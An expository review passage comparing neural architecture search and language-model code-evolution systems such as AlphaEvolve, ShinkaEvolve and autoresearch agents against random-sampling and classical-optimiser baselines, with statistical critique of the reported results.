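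For a fair comparison, the older network must also be trained with the newer recipe. In *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*, Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019) retrained three networks, each with a plain 100-epoch recipe and with the recipe from the DARTS paper. One was ResNet-110, a hand-made design. Another was a ResNeXt network, the best of a random sample from a space that people had built around another hand-made design, widened for this test.

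| CIFAR-10 error | As first published | Plain recipe | DARTS recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 6.61% | 5.91% | 3.65% |
| ResNeXt | – | 4.90% | 2.75% |
| DARTS | 2.83% | 5.21% | 2.63% |

In the published figures, DARTS has less than half the error of ResNet-110. When both are trained with the DARTS recipe, the gap shrinks to about one percentage point. ResNeXt does slightly worse than DARTS when both use that recipe and slightly better when both use the plain one.

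Combining these errors with the 2.97% average error of Yang and colleagues' 214 random designs gives a rough breakdown of the improvement from the original ResNet-110 to the retrained DARTS network:

$$\underbrace{6.61 - 3.65}_{\text{recipe: } 2.96} + \underbrace{3.65 - 2.97}_{\text{space: } 0.68} + \underbrace{2.97 - 2.63}_{\text{search and selection: } 0.34} = 3.98.$$

The training recipe accounts for about three quarters of the improvement, and the search accounts for at most a tenth. These shares are approximate because the numbers come from two laboratories and the DARTS network has twice as many weights as ResNet-110. The search's share also includes any luck in picking the published cell.

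On ImageNet, too, part of the apparent gain came from training. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) retrained MobileNetV2, a hand-designed network for phones, and MnasNet, which was found by a search. The published accuracies were 72.0% for MobileNetV2 and 74.5% for MnasNet. When both were trained with the same recipe, they reached 73.3% and 74.5%, so the gap fell from 2.5 points to 1.2. MnasNet still seems to be the better architecture, though it takes about 9% longer to process an image.

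Using the same recipe for every network can still bias the comparison, because a recipe can suit one network better than another. In *Designing Network Design Spaces*, Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020) retrained the EfficientNet family, which came from a search plus a rule for enlarging the result. With a plain recipe, EfficientNet-B5 had an error of 21.5%, compared with 16.7% as published. The smaller EfficientNet-B4 did slightly better with the same plain recipe, at 21.2%, which suggests that the recipe was a poor fit for the larger network. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting results both with and without the training extras.

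### Comparing whole spaces

Comparing search spaces by their best networks is misleading if one team has tried more networks than another. Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues repeatedly drew a sample of 100 networks and a sample of 1,000 from the same space. The best network in the larger sample beat the best in the smaller one in 90% of the trials. That is about what chance would produce, because the larger sample held 1,000 of the 1,100 networks, or about 91%.

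They proposed comparing the full distribution of errors instead. For each space, *F(e)* is the share of sampled networks with an error below *e*. The difference between two spaces is the largest gap between their curves,

$$D = \max_e |F_1(e) - F_2(e)|.$$

Radosavovic and colleagues trained about 1,000 random networks from each of five NAS spaces on CIFAR-10, using the same recipe and adjusting for network size. The DARTS space was the best, and the older NASNet and AmoebaNet spaces were clearly the worst. At some level of error, the share of networks that did better was 51 percentage points higher in the DARTS space than in the NASNet space (*D* = 0.51). Papers that presented new search algorithms had thus also been using better spaces, which probably explains part of the progress from one paper to the next.

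A space built around the hand-designed ResNeXt was almost as good as the DARTS space when the researchers matched networks by number of weights (*D* = 0.09). When they matched networks by computation instead, DARTS was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10, and the NAS spaces were considerably ahead on ImageNet. The NAS spaces therefore improved on this conventional design, mainly by giving more accuracy for the same computation.

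In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition* (2019), Xie, Kirillov and colleagues wired networks at random, using three standard methods for generating random graphs. One links each pair of points with a fixed probability. Another adds points one at a time and favours links to points that already have many links. The third, the Watts–Strogatz method, arranges the points in a ring, links each to its neighbours, and then moves some links at random. Every point became a small unit of the same design, which adds up its inputs with learned weights, applies a convolution and passes on the result.

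Xie and colleagues generated five random networks for each setting and reported their average accuracy, so selecting the best one could not inflate the score. On ImageNet, the best Watts–Strogatz setting averaged 79.0%, compared with 77.1% for the hand-designed ResNet-50, which needs about the same computation but has fewer weights. Among smaller networks, the random networks averaged 74.7%, compared with 73.1% for DARTS, 74.0% for NASNet-A and 75.7% for the best AmoebaNet. The largest searched networks still scored about a point higher than the largest random ones, but they used more computation and longer training.

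Networks from the same generator had similar accuracies, usually with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points, but the averages for different generators were as much as three points apart. The choice of generator therefore affected accuracy far more than which network it produced. People chose the generator by comparing settings, apparently on the same images they used for the final scores, so the winning average may be slightly too high.

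### Spaces in which search beats chance

Crediting the search with the quality of the DARTS space is a mistake, but so is concluding from that space that search is useless. Wan and colleagues estimated that about 60% of new-method papers at three leading conferences in the preceding year had reported results only in the DARTS space or close relatives of it. Results from such a narrow range of spaces provide little evidence about search in general.

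Bender and colleagues tested TuNAS, a search method that combines reinforcement learning with shared weights, in three progressively larger spaces of neural networks for phones. All networks had to run at about the same speed, as many practical applications require. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet validation images, with TuNAS averaged over five complete searches. The reference is the best network already known in each space.

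| Designs in the space | Average random design | Best of 250 random designs | TuNAS | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 10<sup>21</sup> | 74.1% | 75.6% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| about 10<sup>28</sup> | 72.1% | 74.8% | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| about 10<sup>43</sup> | 71.7% | 74.9% | 76.6% | 76.5% |

As the search space grew, the average random design got worse and TuNAS's lead over random search rose from 0.7 points to 1.7. One TuNAS run used about as much compute as training 15 to 30 random designs, so random search lost despite using at least eight times as much compute. This is strong evidence for the method claim, although some of the advantage may come from shared weights, which the random search did not use, rather than from reinforcement learning. The result claim is weaker because TuNAS only just matched networks that researchers already had.

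*AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes a search over a much more general space of whole learning algorithms, where good candidates are rare even for easy problems. Evolution outperformed random search by a wide margin as the tasks became harder.

However, a wide search space does not guarantee a good result. In *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations*, Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues (2026) used basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication to search for networks that predict the next item in a sequence. They argue that narrow search spaces probably kept NAS from discovering self-attention before people did. A search limited to convolutions, for example, could not have found it. Self-attention lets a network weigh the relevance of different positions in a text and is the core of the Transformer, the design behind most language models.

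Each search tried 1,000 candidates. On a small set of Shakespeare's plays, the networks found from scratch had an average perplexity of 6.11, about the same as a small Transformer's 6.14. On a harder collection of children's stories, they averaged 18.36, about twice the Transformer's 9.00. Starting the search from the Transformer instead gave a perplexity of 9.12, no better than the Transformer itself. A space this wide may contain good designs that a simple evolutionary search can't find in 1,000 attempts.

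### Who made the discovery

Zoph and colleagues described the NASNet search space as the key contribution of their paper. They chose operations that were common in published networks. Reinforcement learning still beat random search by more than one percentage point after short training runs, but the gap was smaller than in Zoph and Le's earlier work. Zoph and colleagues took the smaller gap as a sign that the space was well constructed.

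People can make a discovery by designing the search space. In 2020, Radosavovic and colleagues started with a space of about 10<sup>18</sup> networks and narrowed it in steps. At each step, they trained 500 random networks for ten epochs, looked for patterns among the good ones, and turned those patterns into rules. One rule the researchers found this way was that layers should get wider towards the end of the network. The final space, RegNet, had about 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> designs, and trying about 32 at random was usually enough to find a good one. RegNet kept its advantage with larger networks, longer training and other building blocks, so the rules held beyond the small experiments that produced them.

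Credit is harder to assign when one search supplies ideas for the next. The smallest space in the TuNAS experiments used layer widths close to those the MnasNet search had found. When Bender and colleagues replaced these widths with simple doubling rules and searched again, test accuracy fell from 75.0% to between 73.5% and 74.0%. A test of TuNAS would count the original widths as part of the search space, even though an earlier automated search had largely found them. The two rules that Wan and colleagues used also came from studying thousands of searched designs. Random sampling can therefore show how much the latest search added, but not how much earlier searches contributed to the space.

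Human choices remain important even in very general search spaces. All the networks that Woehrle and colleagues found used some variant of self-attention, but this is weak evidence of independent rediscovery. Convolution was the only other way their set of operations could combine information across positions, and they had added one operation partly to make attention-like designs easier to build. Xie and colleagues describe human work as shifting from network engineering to "network generator engineering". For research agents, the prompt and the way people formulate the problem can shape the results in a similar way.

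## Language-model agents against simple baselines

In the standard NAS search spaces, random choice did about as well as many search algorithms, largely because people had filled those spaces with good designs. When a language model proposes the candidates, the corresponding baseline is to ask it for many programs separately and keep the best one. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared this baseline and a slightly more elaborate one with purpose-built search systems in four domains. In each domain, at least one of the two baselines did about as well as the purpose-built system.

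### AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's code-evolution system. The user writes a problem statement and a starting program, usually a naive solution. A language model writes altered versions of the better programs, and an evaluator, typically supplied by the user, scores each one (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*). According to Google DeepMind (2025), the fast model Gemini Flash provides a wide range of ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro provides fewer but better ones.

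AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so outsiders usually test similar systems. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) developed one such system, ShinkaEvolve, at Sakana AI to find good programs with fewer attempts. *The Little Scientist* (2026) lists its main additions: a rule for choosing which programs to build on, a filter that rejects new programs too similar to old ones, and a rule that learns which of several language models to call. With these, ShinkaEvolve matched or beat the best known solutions on several tasks, in some cases with only 150 programs.

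Developers often compare such systems with one another. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), for example, a new system beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, on 6 of 9 problems with the same budget. This comparison does not show whether any of these elaborate systems beats plain sampling.

### The two baselines

The first baseline is independent sampling. Gideoni and colleagues sent a language model the same prompt up to 2,000 times, ran every program it wrote and kept the best. They call this "random sampling", but it corresponds to random search in NAS because it keeps only the best result.

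The second baseline is sequential sampling. The model first writes 20 programs. For each program in each later generation, the prompt also includes three programs chosen at random from those in the previous generation that ran successfully, along with their scores. After ten generations, the process restarts from scratch. The procedure favours high-scoring programs only in the final choice, although the model can see which of its three examples scored best.

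Both baselines fit in a single file of code. Independent sampling has no settings of its own and sequential sampling has three, while ShinkaEvolve has tens of settings.

Poor setup is less likely than usual to explain ShinkaEvolve's weak result because Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI, Risi works there, and Lange, who led ShinkaEvolve's development, helped with the runs. The researchers also adjusted some of its settings because the defaults were not competitive.

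### Results in four domains

| Domain | Budget per method | Compared with | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | As good or better on 4 of 9 | As good or better on 6 of 9 |
| Combinatorial optimisation (ALE-Bench LITE) | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | Better on 8 of 10 | Better on 8 of 10 |
| Kaggle machine-learning competitions | 24 hours on one GPU | AIDE | Better on 2 of 10 | Better on 6 of 10 |
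| Design of question-answering agents | About 50 to 90 evaluations | ShinkaEvolve and ADAS | No clear difference from ShinkaEvolve | Not tested |

The nine mathematical problems came from the AlphaEvolve paper. One is to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Another, the kissing problem, is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models.

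| Problem | AlphaEvolve, as published | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Kissing number (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
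| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

"As good or better" counts ties in favor of whichever method it describes. Over all nine problems, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve twice, tied twice and lost five times. Sequential sampling won four times, tied twice and lost three times. On these problems, the results therefore support the claim that sequential sampling performs about as well as ShinkaEvolve, but suggest that independent sampling is somewhat worse.

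AlphaEvolve's published results beat sequential sampling on five of the nine problems, by a wide margin on the kissing number, so the comparison doesn't show that simple sampling matches AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve's developers probably had a much larger budget and gave it more expert knowledge, so nobody can tell how much of the lead came from evolution.

A further weakness is that Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. They could estimate the baselines' reliability much better. If *c* of *n* independently sampled programs match ShinkaEvolve's score, the chance that a smaller budget of *k* programs includes at least one of them is

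$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With two such programs among 2,000, a budget of 1,000 programs would succeed about 75% of the time. By this measure, both baselines compared well with ShinkaEvolve at every budget up to $20. But the calculation treats ShinkaEvolve's single score as a fixed target, although another run might have scored higher or lower.

ALE-Bench LITE has ten programming-contest problems with no known exact solution, so programs compete on the quality of their approximate answers. Each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of them. If a baseline were only as good as ShinkaEvolve, it would still win at least eight of ten about 5% of the time, so this is moderate evidence that the baselines are better with a budget of 50 attempts. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve may waste some of its attempts by editing parts of a program instead of rewriting it, or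 may commit too early to a poor approach.

AIDE, the system in the Kaggle comparison, grows a tree of solutions and keeps improving the best one. Sequential sampling beat it on six of ten competitions, but a fair coin would land heads six or more times in ten tosses 38% of the time, so this result does not show that either is better. Independent sampling was clearly worse, with only two wins. The language model's first attempts at Kaggle tasks almost never ran without errors, so it needed feedback on its programs, and Gideoni and colleagues had to add a debugging step to both baselines.

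### How much the search space contributes

Gideoni and colleagues attribute much of the performance to how people set up each problem. They tested this on the uncertainty inequality, which limits how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform can both stop being negative. A program searches for a good function by adjusting the coefficients of a sum of polynomials.

AlphaEvolve used a formulation with four polynomial terms from earlier mathematical work and lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight terms and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. With this new formulation, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. The researchers' change to the formulation improved the bound by more than ten times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had.

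Shrinking the search space also affected all methods about equally. When the researchers capped the circles' radii at 0.1, slightly below the radius of the largest circle in good packings, all three methods scored 2.514.

These experiments show that the choice of search method makes little difference once every method can reach the best solution in the space. On the kissing number problem, however, none of the methods that Gideoni and colleagues ran got past 438 spheres, though a construction with 593 was possible, so a better search could still have helped.

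People put a lot of work into these formulations. In a study of AlphaEvolve users, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), subject experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and developing scoring methods that led to valid solutions. Similarly, much of the gain in NAS came from the people who designed the search space.

### Expert hints in the prompt

Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve on circle packing with two prompts. The default prompt states the best known result, suggests placing larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and recommends specific optimisation software. ShinkaEvolve found its best published packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

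Three runs of each are too few to be sure that the hints helped. If they made no difference, four successes in six runs would still fall this favourably for the hints one time in five. But the runs do illustrate the problem with relying on a single run. With the same minimal prompt, ShinkaEvolve usually fell short of the circle-packing score it got in the main comparison, so a second run there could easily have put sequential sampling ahead.

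The hints did not help the baselines. With ShinkaEvolve's prompt, the score for independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and the score for sequential sampling fell from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues speculate that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct errors that their system tended to make. In an earlier experiment, independent sampling found ShinkaEvolve's packing when the prompt included a function that computed the largest possible radii exactly. A fair comparison therefore has to control both the hints and the budget.

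*Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) supports this with another task, speeding up a standard numerical calculation. ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling each had 200 programs to try. Both improved substantially on a well-developed starting program. Independent sampling did worst when it started from a basic program and a less informative prompt.

### Noisy scoring and evaluation cascades

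In the fourth domain, each system designed a scaffold, a program that calls a language model several times and combines its answers. The scaffold had to answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with at most ten calls to a small model per question. Majority voting, a simple human design, asks the model the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer.

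The search systems scored each scaffold three times on the 30 questions from 2024, then tested the highest-scoring one on the 2025 questions. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for the selected scaffolds, compared with about five for majority voting. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain the drop for majority voting. Every automatically designed scaffold did worse than majority voting on the 2025 questions.

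The searches had mostly picked scaffolds with lucky scores. When Gideoni and colleagues evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times, the scaffolds' validation accuracies were lower than first reported. They also estimated that ShinkaEvolve's scaffold would beat the one from independent sampling in 49% of single evaluations, which is roughly a tie.

More evaluations reduce the noise but cost more. Even ten repetitions leave a standard deviation of over one percentage point, and reducing it to half a point would take more than 60. Gideoni and colleagues recommend an evaluation cascade, which scores every scaffold a few times and then scores only the top 20% many more times. They estimate that this costs half as much as evaluating every scaffold thoroughly. They chose the finalist with the highest probability of beating all the others when each runs once.

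With this procedure, independent sampling found a scaffold that outperformed everything the earlier searches had picked. But the scaffold only did about as well as majority voting over ten answers, a simple method that people already knew.

### Autoresearch and classical optimisers

Mathematical bounds are easy to check, but finding them is not machine-learning research. Ferreira and colleagues tested agents on Karpathy's autoresearch, a task closer to NAS in which an agent tries to improve a small language model with about 50 million weights. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. The starting configuration scored about 0.991.

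Ferreira and colleagues compared nine methods: four classical, four based on language models, and one hybrid. Each had 24 hours of training time on one GPU and ran three times with different random seeds. The classical methods could change 14 settings. One of these methods, TPE, uses past results to estimate where good settings are likely to be and samples more there.

| Method | Language model | What it could change | Bits per byte (mean ± standard deviation) |
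|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur (hybrid) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |
| Centaur (hybrid) | Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion weights | 14 settings | 0.9766 ± 0.0008 |
| TPE | – | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Code-editing agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole training script | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| CMA-ES | – | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
| Code-editing agent | Qwen3.5, 27 billion weights | Whole training script | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
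| Random search | – | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| Agent limited to settings | Qwen3.5, 27 billion weights | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the code-editing agent with Claude Opus 4.6 "still falls short" of TPE, but the difference lies well inside the noise. Dividing it by its standard error gives

$$\frac{0.9770-0.9768}{\sqrt{(0.0019^2+0.0027^2)/3}} \approx \frac{0.0002}{0.0019} \approx 0.1.$$

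A difference usually has to be at least twice its standard error to count as evidence, and even larger with only three runs. TPE and the agent are therefore tied in these data. Both beat random search by about 0.010, more than five standard errors.

Part of TPE's advantage over random search came from avoiding crashes. Some combinations of settings need more memory than the GPU has, and these caused 56% of random search's trials to fail, compared with 11% of TPE's. The agent limited to the 14 settings rarely crashed, but it stayed so close to the starting configuration that it did worse than random search.

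The tie with TPE may slightly overstate the agent's performance, because the 24 hours excluded the time the language model took to write its proposals. The two methods also searched different spaces. The agent could rewrite anything in the script, including the model's architecture, but this gave it no measurable advantage within 24 hours.

Centaur combines a language model with CMA-ES, a classical method that samples settings from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards the better ones. On 30% of trials, the language model receives CMA-ES's proposal, the current distribution and recent results, and may replace the proposal. CMA-ES updates its distribution using the outcome either way. In one case, the language model rounded odd batch sizes to powers of two, which suit the hardware better, and chose a type of attention that uses less memory.

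Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average, about two standard errors ahead of TPE. That suggests an advantage, but this was the best of six versions of Centaur with different language models, and the version with the smallest model only tied with TPE. Giving the language model more control made the results worse. When Qwen3.5-27B handled 80% of trials, the average was 0.9902, close to the starting score. In one run that the researchers examined closely, the language model handled 32% of the trials and produced 25% of the improvements, so its proposals were no more likely to be improvements than those of CMA-ES.

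### Later comparisons with newer models

*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, November 2026) directly tested evolution against independent sampling on equal budgets. Each method used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had 600,000 tokens (the units of text that language models read and write) for each of 40 contest problems. The researchers published their predictions before the main experiment and ran each method three times.

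They also included refinement, in which the model writes a program, sees its test results and error messages, and revises it. Independent refinement does this for six turns and then starts over. FlashEvolve, their own system, adds rules for building on the best program so far and for abandoning attempts that stall.

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve, as reimplemented by Xu and colleagues | 27 | 1402 |
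| Independent sampling | 96 | 1426 |
| AIDE, as reimplemented by Xu and colleagues | 47 | 1429 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1542 |
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1560 |

ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling again scored about the same. ShinkaEvolve tested far fewer programs because it puts earlier programs into each prompt, which uses up tokens. This only partly explains its low score, because in an earlier batch the reimplementation had twice the tokens, tested more programs than FlashEvolve, and still scored 108 points lower.

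Independent refinement beat independent sampling by 133 points, so learning from feedback helped. FlashEvolve's extra rules produced no measurable further gain. But the advantage of refinement varies by task and model. On ten contests held after Claude Sonnet 4.6's knowledge cutoff, independent sampling scored 75.2% of the best result any compared method reached, independent refinement 73.2%, and ShinkaEvolve 62.1%. With Gemini 3 Flash, all the methods tested scored within 42 points of one another.

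In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) criticised the baselines of Gideoni and colleagues for not consistently beating both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any domain. Their alternative keeps only the best program found so far, asks a language model for 64 or 512 edits of it, and replaces the program if an edit does at least as well. With small open models, this method beat AlphaEvolve's published results on circle packing and on a problem about overlapping functions, though by less than 0.01% in each case. On a third problem, it did no better than independent sampling. Like the experiment by Xu and colleagues, this suggests that building on earlier results is useful but that a large archive of programs may be unnecessary.

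Zou and colleagues found something similar in machine-learning research. They ran six agents on 18 tasks, all with GPT-5.4, and scored improvement as a share of each metric's full range. The greedy rule from autoresearch averaged 0.192, almost the same as the best tree search (0.193) and ahead of AIDE (0.178) and OpenEvolve (0.151). Zhengyao Jiang, one of AIDE's developers, was a co-author of the study.

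The greedy rule did best on tasks where small edits often helped, but came sixth of seven on tasks where they rarely helped. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts greedily and branches out when progress stops. This agent averaged 0.208, but they designed it after seeing results on the same tasks, so it needs testing on new ones.

The closest thing to a reply from AlphaEvolve's developers is a paper on mathematical proof that several of them worked on, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026). The team's most elaborate agent, which combined evolution with a specialised theorem prover, solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The team then gave those nine problems to a basic agent, which repeatedly writes a proof, checks it with the program Lean and revises it. The basic agent also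 solved all nine.

The elaborate agent cost two to five times less than the basic agent on two of the hardest problems, but about twice as much on most of the others that both agents ran on. Tsoukalas and colleagues called the basic agent's success surprising and expect the elaborate agent's remaining advantage to shrink as language models improve. They did not run the basic agent on the other 344 problems, so its overall success rate is unknown.

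A well-designed agent may still make a large difference. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a stronger model rewrote the AIDE agent over 85 rounds. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $5 per problem, the rewritten agent scored 1790 on ten contest problems, up from 1536 before the rewriting. Independent refinement scored 1566 under nearly the same conditions. The $5 limit excludes the cost of the rewriting, which took about eight days, but the result is evidence that some agent designs beat simple ones.

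### Why a tie means something different for language models

A random draw in NAS reflects only the knowledge that people built into the search space, and the chance that it is good enough equals the share of good designs in that space. A program drawn from a strong language model also reflects what the model learned from its training data, including published research and code. Its chance of being good enough therefore also depends on the model and the prompt, and can be high even when good programs are extremely rare among all possible programs.

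Changing the language model shows how much knowledge it supplies. When Tsoukalas and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with smaller models, the basic agent solved none of the nine problems. On autoresearch, the code-editing agent made no progress with the smallest Qwen model, scoring 0.9910, but reached 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6.

When evolution only ties with independent sampling, the method claim fails for the evolutionary search. It may still hold for the AI system as a whole, because both methods use the language model, which may account for most of their performance. Testing the whole system requires a baseline without a language model, such as TPE or random search. On autoresearch, the agent with Claude Opus 4.6 beat random search and tied with TPE.

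That baseline must also start from equally good settings. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) examines a language model that seemed to find good settings quickly for models trained on tabular data. Most of its lead came from its default starting configuration. Its own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points in validation and nothing measurable on held-out data. When classical search started from the same defaults, it caught up within a few trials and then moved ahead. Ferreira and colleagues started all nine methods from the same configuration, so a head start does not explain the agent's win over random search.

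## Whether agents invent methods or adjust settings

On autoresearch, an agent that could rewrite the whole training script only tied with TPE, which could change just 14 settings. The two kinds of change can still differ in value, because some improvements last longer than others. Once someone has found the best learning rate for a model, tuning it further gains nothing, and the next model may need a different value. A new training objective, or a new operation inside the network, can also improve later models. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of Adam, a rule for updating weights, and layer normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a stable range. People developed each once, and training runs have benefited ever since. The speed claim therefore depends partly on which kind of improvement agents produce.

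### Where tuning ends and invention begins

Chi and colleagues define a hyperparameter, or setting, as a number that the training algorithm takes as given, such as the learning rate. An algorithmic change rewrites the algorithm itself, for example the loss it minimises or its rule for updating weights. The size of the edit does not matter, since a single line of code can replace a learning rule.

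Researchers draw the line between settings and methods in different places. Ferreira and colleagues treat the number of layers as a setting, while Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, counts it as architecture. A learning-rate schedule is usually a setting, but it is part of the method if the task is to design an optimiser.

For each of its 140 tasks, *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) locks the settings that all methods share, such as batch size, and lets the agent change those that define the method. Where the agent can edit the model, the benchmark also caps the number of weights, so the agent cannot win by making the model bigger. Each task includes at least three strong human methods and at least three test settings. Under these rules, agents were far from reliably beating the human methods, and they found tuning easier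 than inventing methods.

Whether an idea counts as tuning or as algorithmic can also depend on the starting code. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, count an idea as tuning if the code's existing options can express it, and as algorithmic if it needs new code. By this rule, switching to a different training objective is tuning if a programmer happened to include that objective as an option.

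### What agents achieved on AI4AI-Bench

AI4AI-Bench contains ten research repositories, each with a different kind of training algorithm. An agent has four hours on one GPU to edit the code and can test its ideas on a proxy score that takes little compute. It submits only source code, which Chi and colleagues then run from a clean start for up to 12 hours. An evaluator that the agent cannot access scores the resulting model. They put the repository's original code through the same procedure.

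The score is 0 for a model that has learned nothing and 0.1 for the original algorithm. For a better result, it is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{q - q_b}{q^* - q_b},$$

where *q* is the quality of the new model, *q<sub>b</sub>* that of the original and *q\** the best possible value. One task is to prune a language model, which means removing about 70% of its weights while doing as little damage as possible. Quality here is the negative logarithm of perplexity, and the best possible perplexity is 1. A submission that lowered perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2 therefore scored

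$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{\ln 53.4 - \ln 16.2}{\ln 53.4} = 0.37.$$

A score of 1.0 represents a theoretical limit, such as a small model solving every problem in a mathematics competition. No human expert attempted the tasks, so a low score does not mean that agents do worse than people.

Chi and colleagues tested six systems at various levels of reasoning effort in 290 attempts. The mean score was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. The result was worse than the original algorithm in 124 attempts. About two thirds of these scored between 0.09 and 0.1, so many of them may be ties. Nineteen attempts produced no usable model.

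Two of the ten tasks account for about 70% of the total margin above 0.1, and the mean on the other eight is about 0.12. One is pruning, where the original procedure does no training and one of the best submissions added a round of fine-tuning. The other is Sokoban, a puzzle game. The original reinforcement-learning algorithm solved 17% of the puzzles, while six submissions solved at least 99%. The submissions that solved every puzzle generated puzzles, labelled each step with the best move and trained the model to imitate those moves.

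These submissions changed how the model learns, but they used known techniques. The Sokoban solution carries over only to tasks where a program can work out the right move. Part of the gain may come from longer training, because the original Sokoban recipe ran for only 46 minutes of the 12 hours available.

### Whether changing the algorithm causes the higher scores

A separate language model classified what each submission had changed. Of the 263 submissions with a classifiable change, 141 altered only the length of the run, its settings, which saved version of the model to keep, or how many weights to train. The other 122 changed how the model learns, through its loss, supervision, update rule or data. The first group averaged 0.126 and the second 0.226.

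The gap of 0.100 is more than four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the agents chose what to change, and Chi and colleagues point out that the stronger systems changed the learning algorithm more often. Differences between systems don't fully explain the gap, because it ran in the same direction within four of the five models they classified. Excluding Sokoban cuts the gap almost in half, with averages of 0.182 and 0.128. Pruning may also widen the gap, since fine-tuning a pruned model counts as a learning change and earns a high score. Comparing submissions within each task would be a better test.

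Reasoning effort is another possible cause of both. From the lowest effort level to the highest, the share of submissions that changed the learning algorithm rose from 8% to 64%, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Chi and colleagues conclude that effort helps mainly by making agents willing to attempt such changes. Their own numbers support only part of this. Even if every learning change raised the score by the full 0.100, the larger share would add

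$$(0.64 - 0.08) \times 0.100 = 0.056,$$

or about half of the observed rise of 0.102.

Higher effort also raised the median number of experiments the GPT-5.6 models evaluated in the four hours, from 4 to 16. Across all systems, 12 of the 19 attempts that produced no model were at the two lowest effort levels. More than half of the GPT-5.6 models' improvement from lowest to highest effort came from two near-perfect Sokoban scores. Changing the learning algorithm probably helps, but these data cannot show by how much.

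### An agent that may only change settings

In a stronger test, the researcher decides in advance what each agent may change. Wijaya did this with autoresearch on three kinds of data: English text, proteins written as strings of amino acids, and drug-like molecules written in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of characters. One agent could change anything in the training script. Another used the same language model, GPT-5.4, but was instructed not to change the architecture. A third method chose architectures at random and left the other settings at their defaults.

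Each search tried about 100 versions of a small Transformer, training each for five minutes. Wijaya repeated every search three to five times, for 3,106 training runs in total. The table gives the best (lowest) bits per byte in each search, averaged over the repeats.

| Method | English | Proteins | SMILES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, unchanged | 1.153 | 3.977 | 0.596 |
| Agent limited to settings | 1.147 | 3.976 | 0.581 |
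| Random architectures | 1.130 | 3.971 | 0.591 |
| Agent free to change anything | 1.123 | 3.967 | 0.586 |

Wijaya credits architecture with whatever the free agent gained beyond the limited one. For English, this is

$$\frac{1.1470 - 1.1228}{1.1528 - 1.1228} = 81\%$$

of the total improvement. For SMILES, the share is −51%, because the free agent did worse than the limited one. It apparently spent much of its budget on architectural changes that did not help, while the limited agent spent all of its budget on settings. The differences for proteins are too small to interpret.

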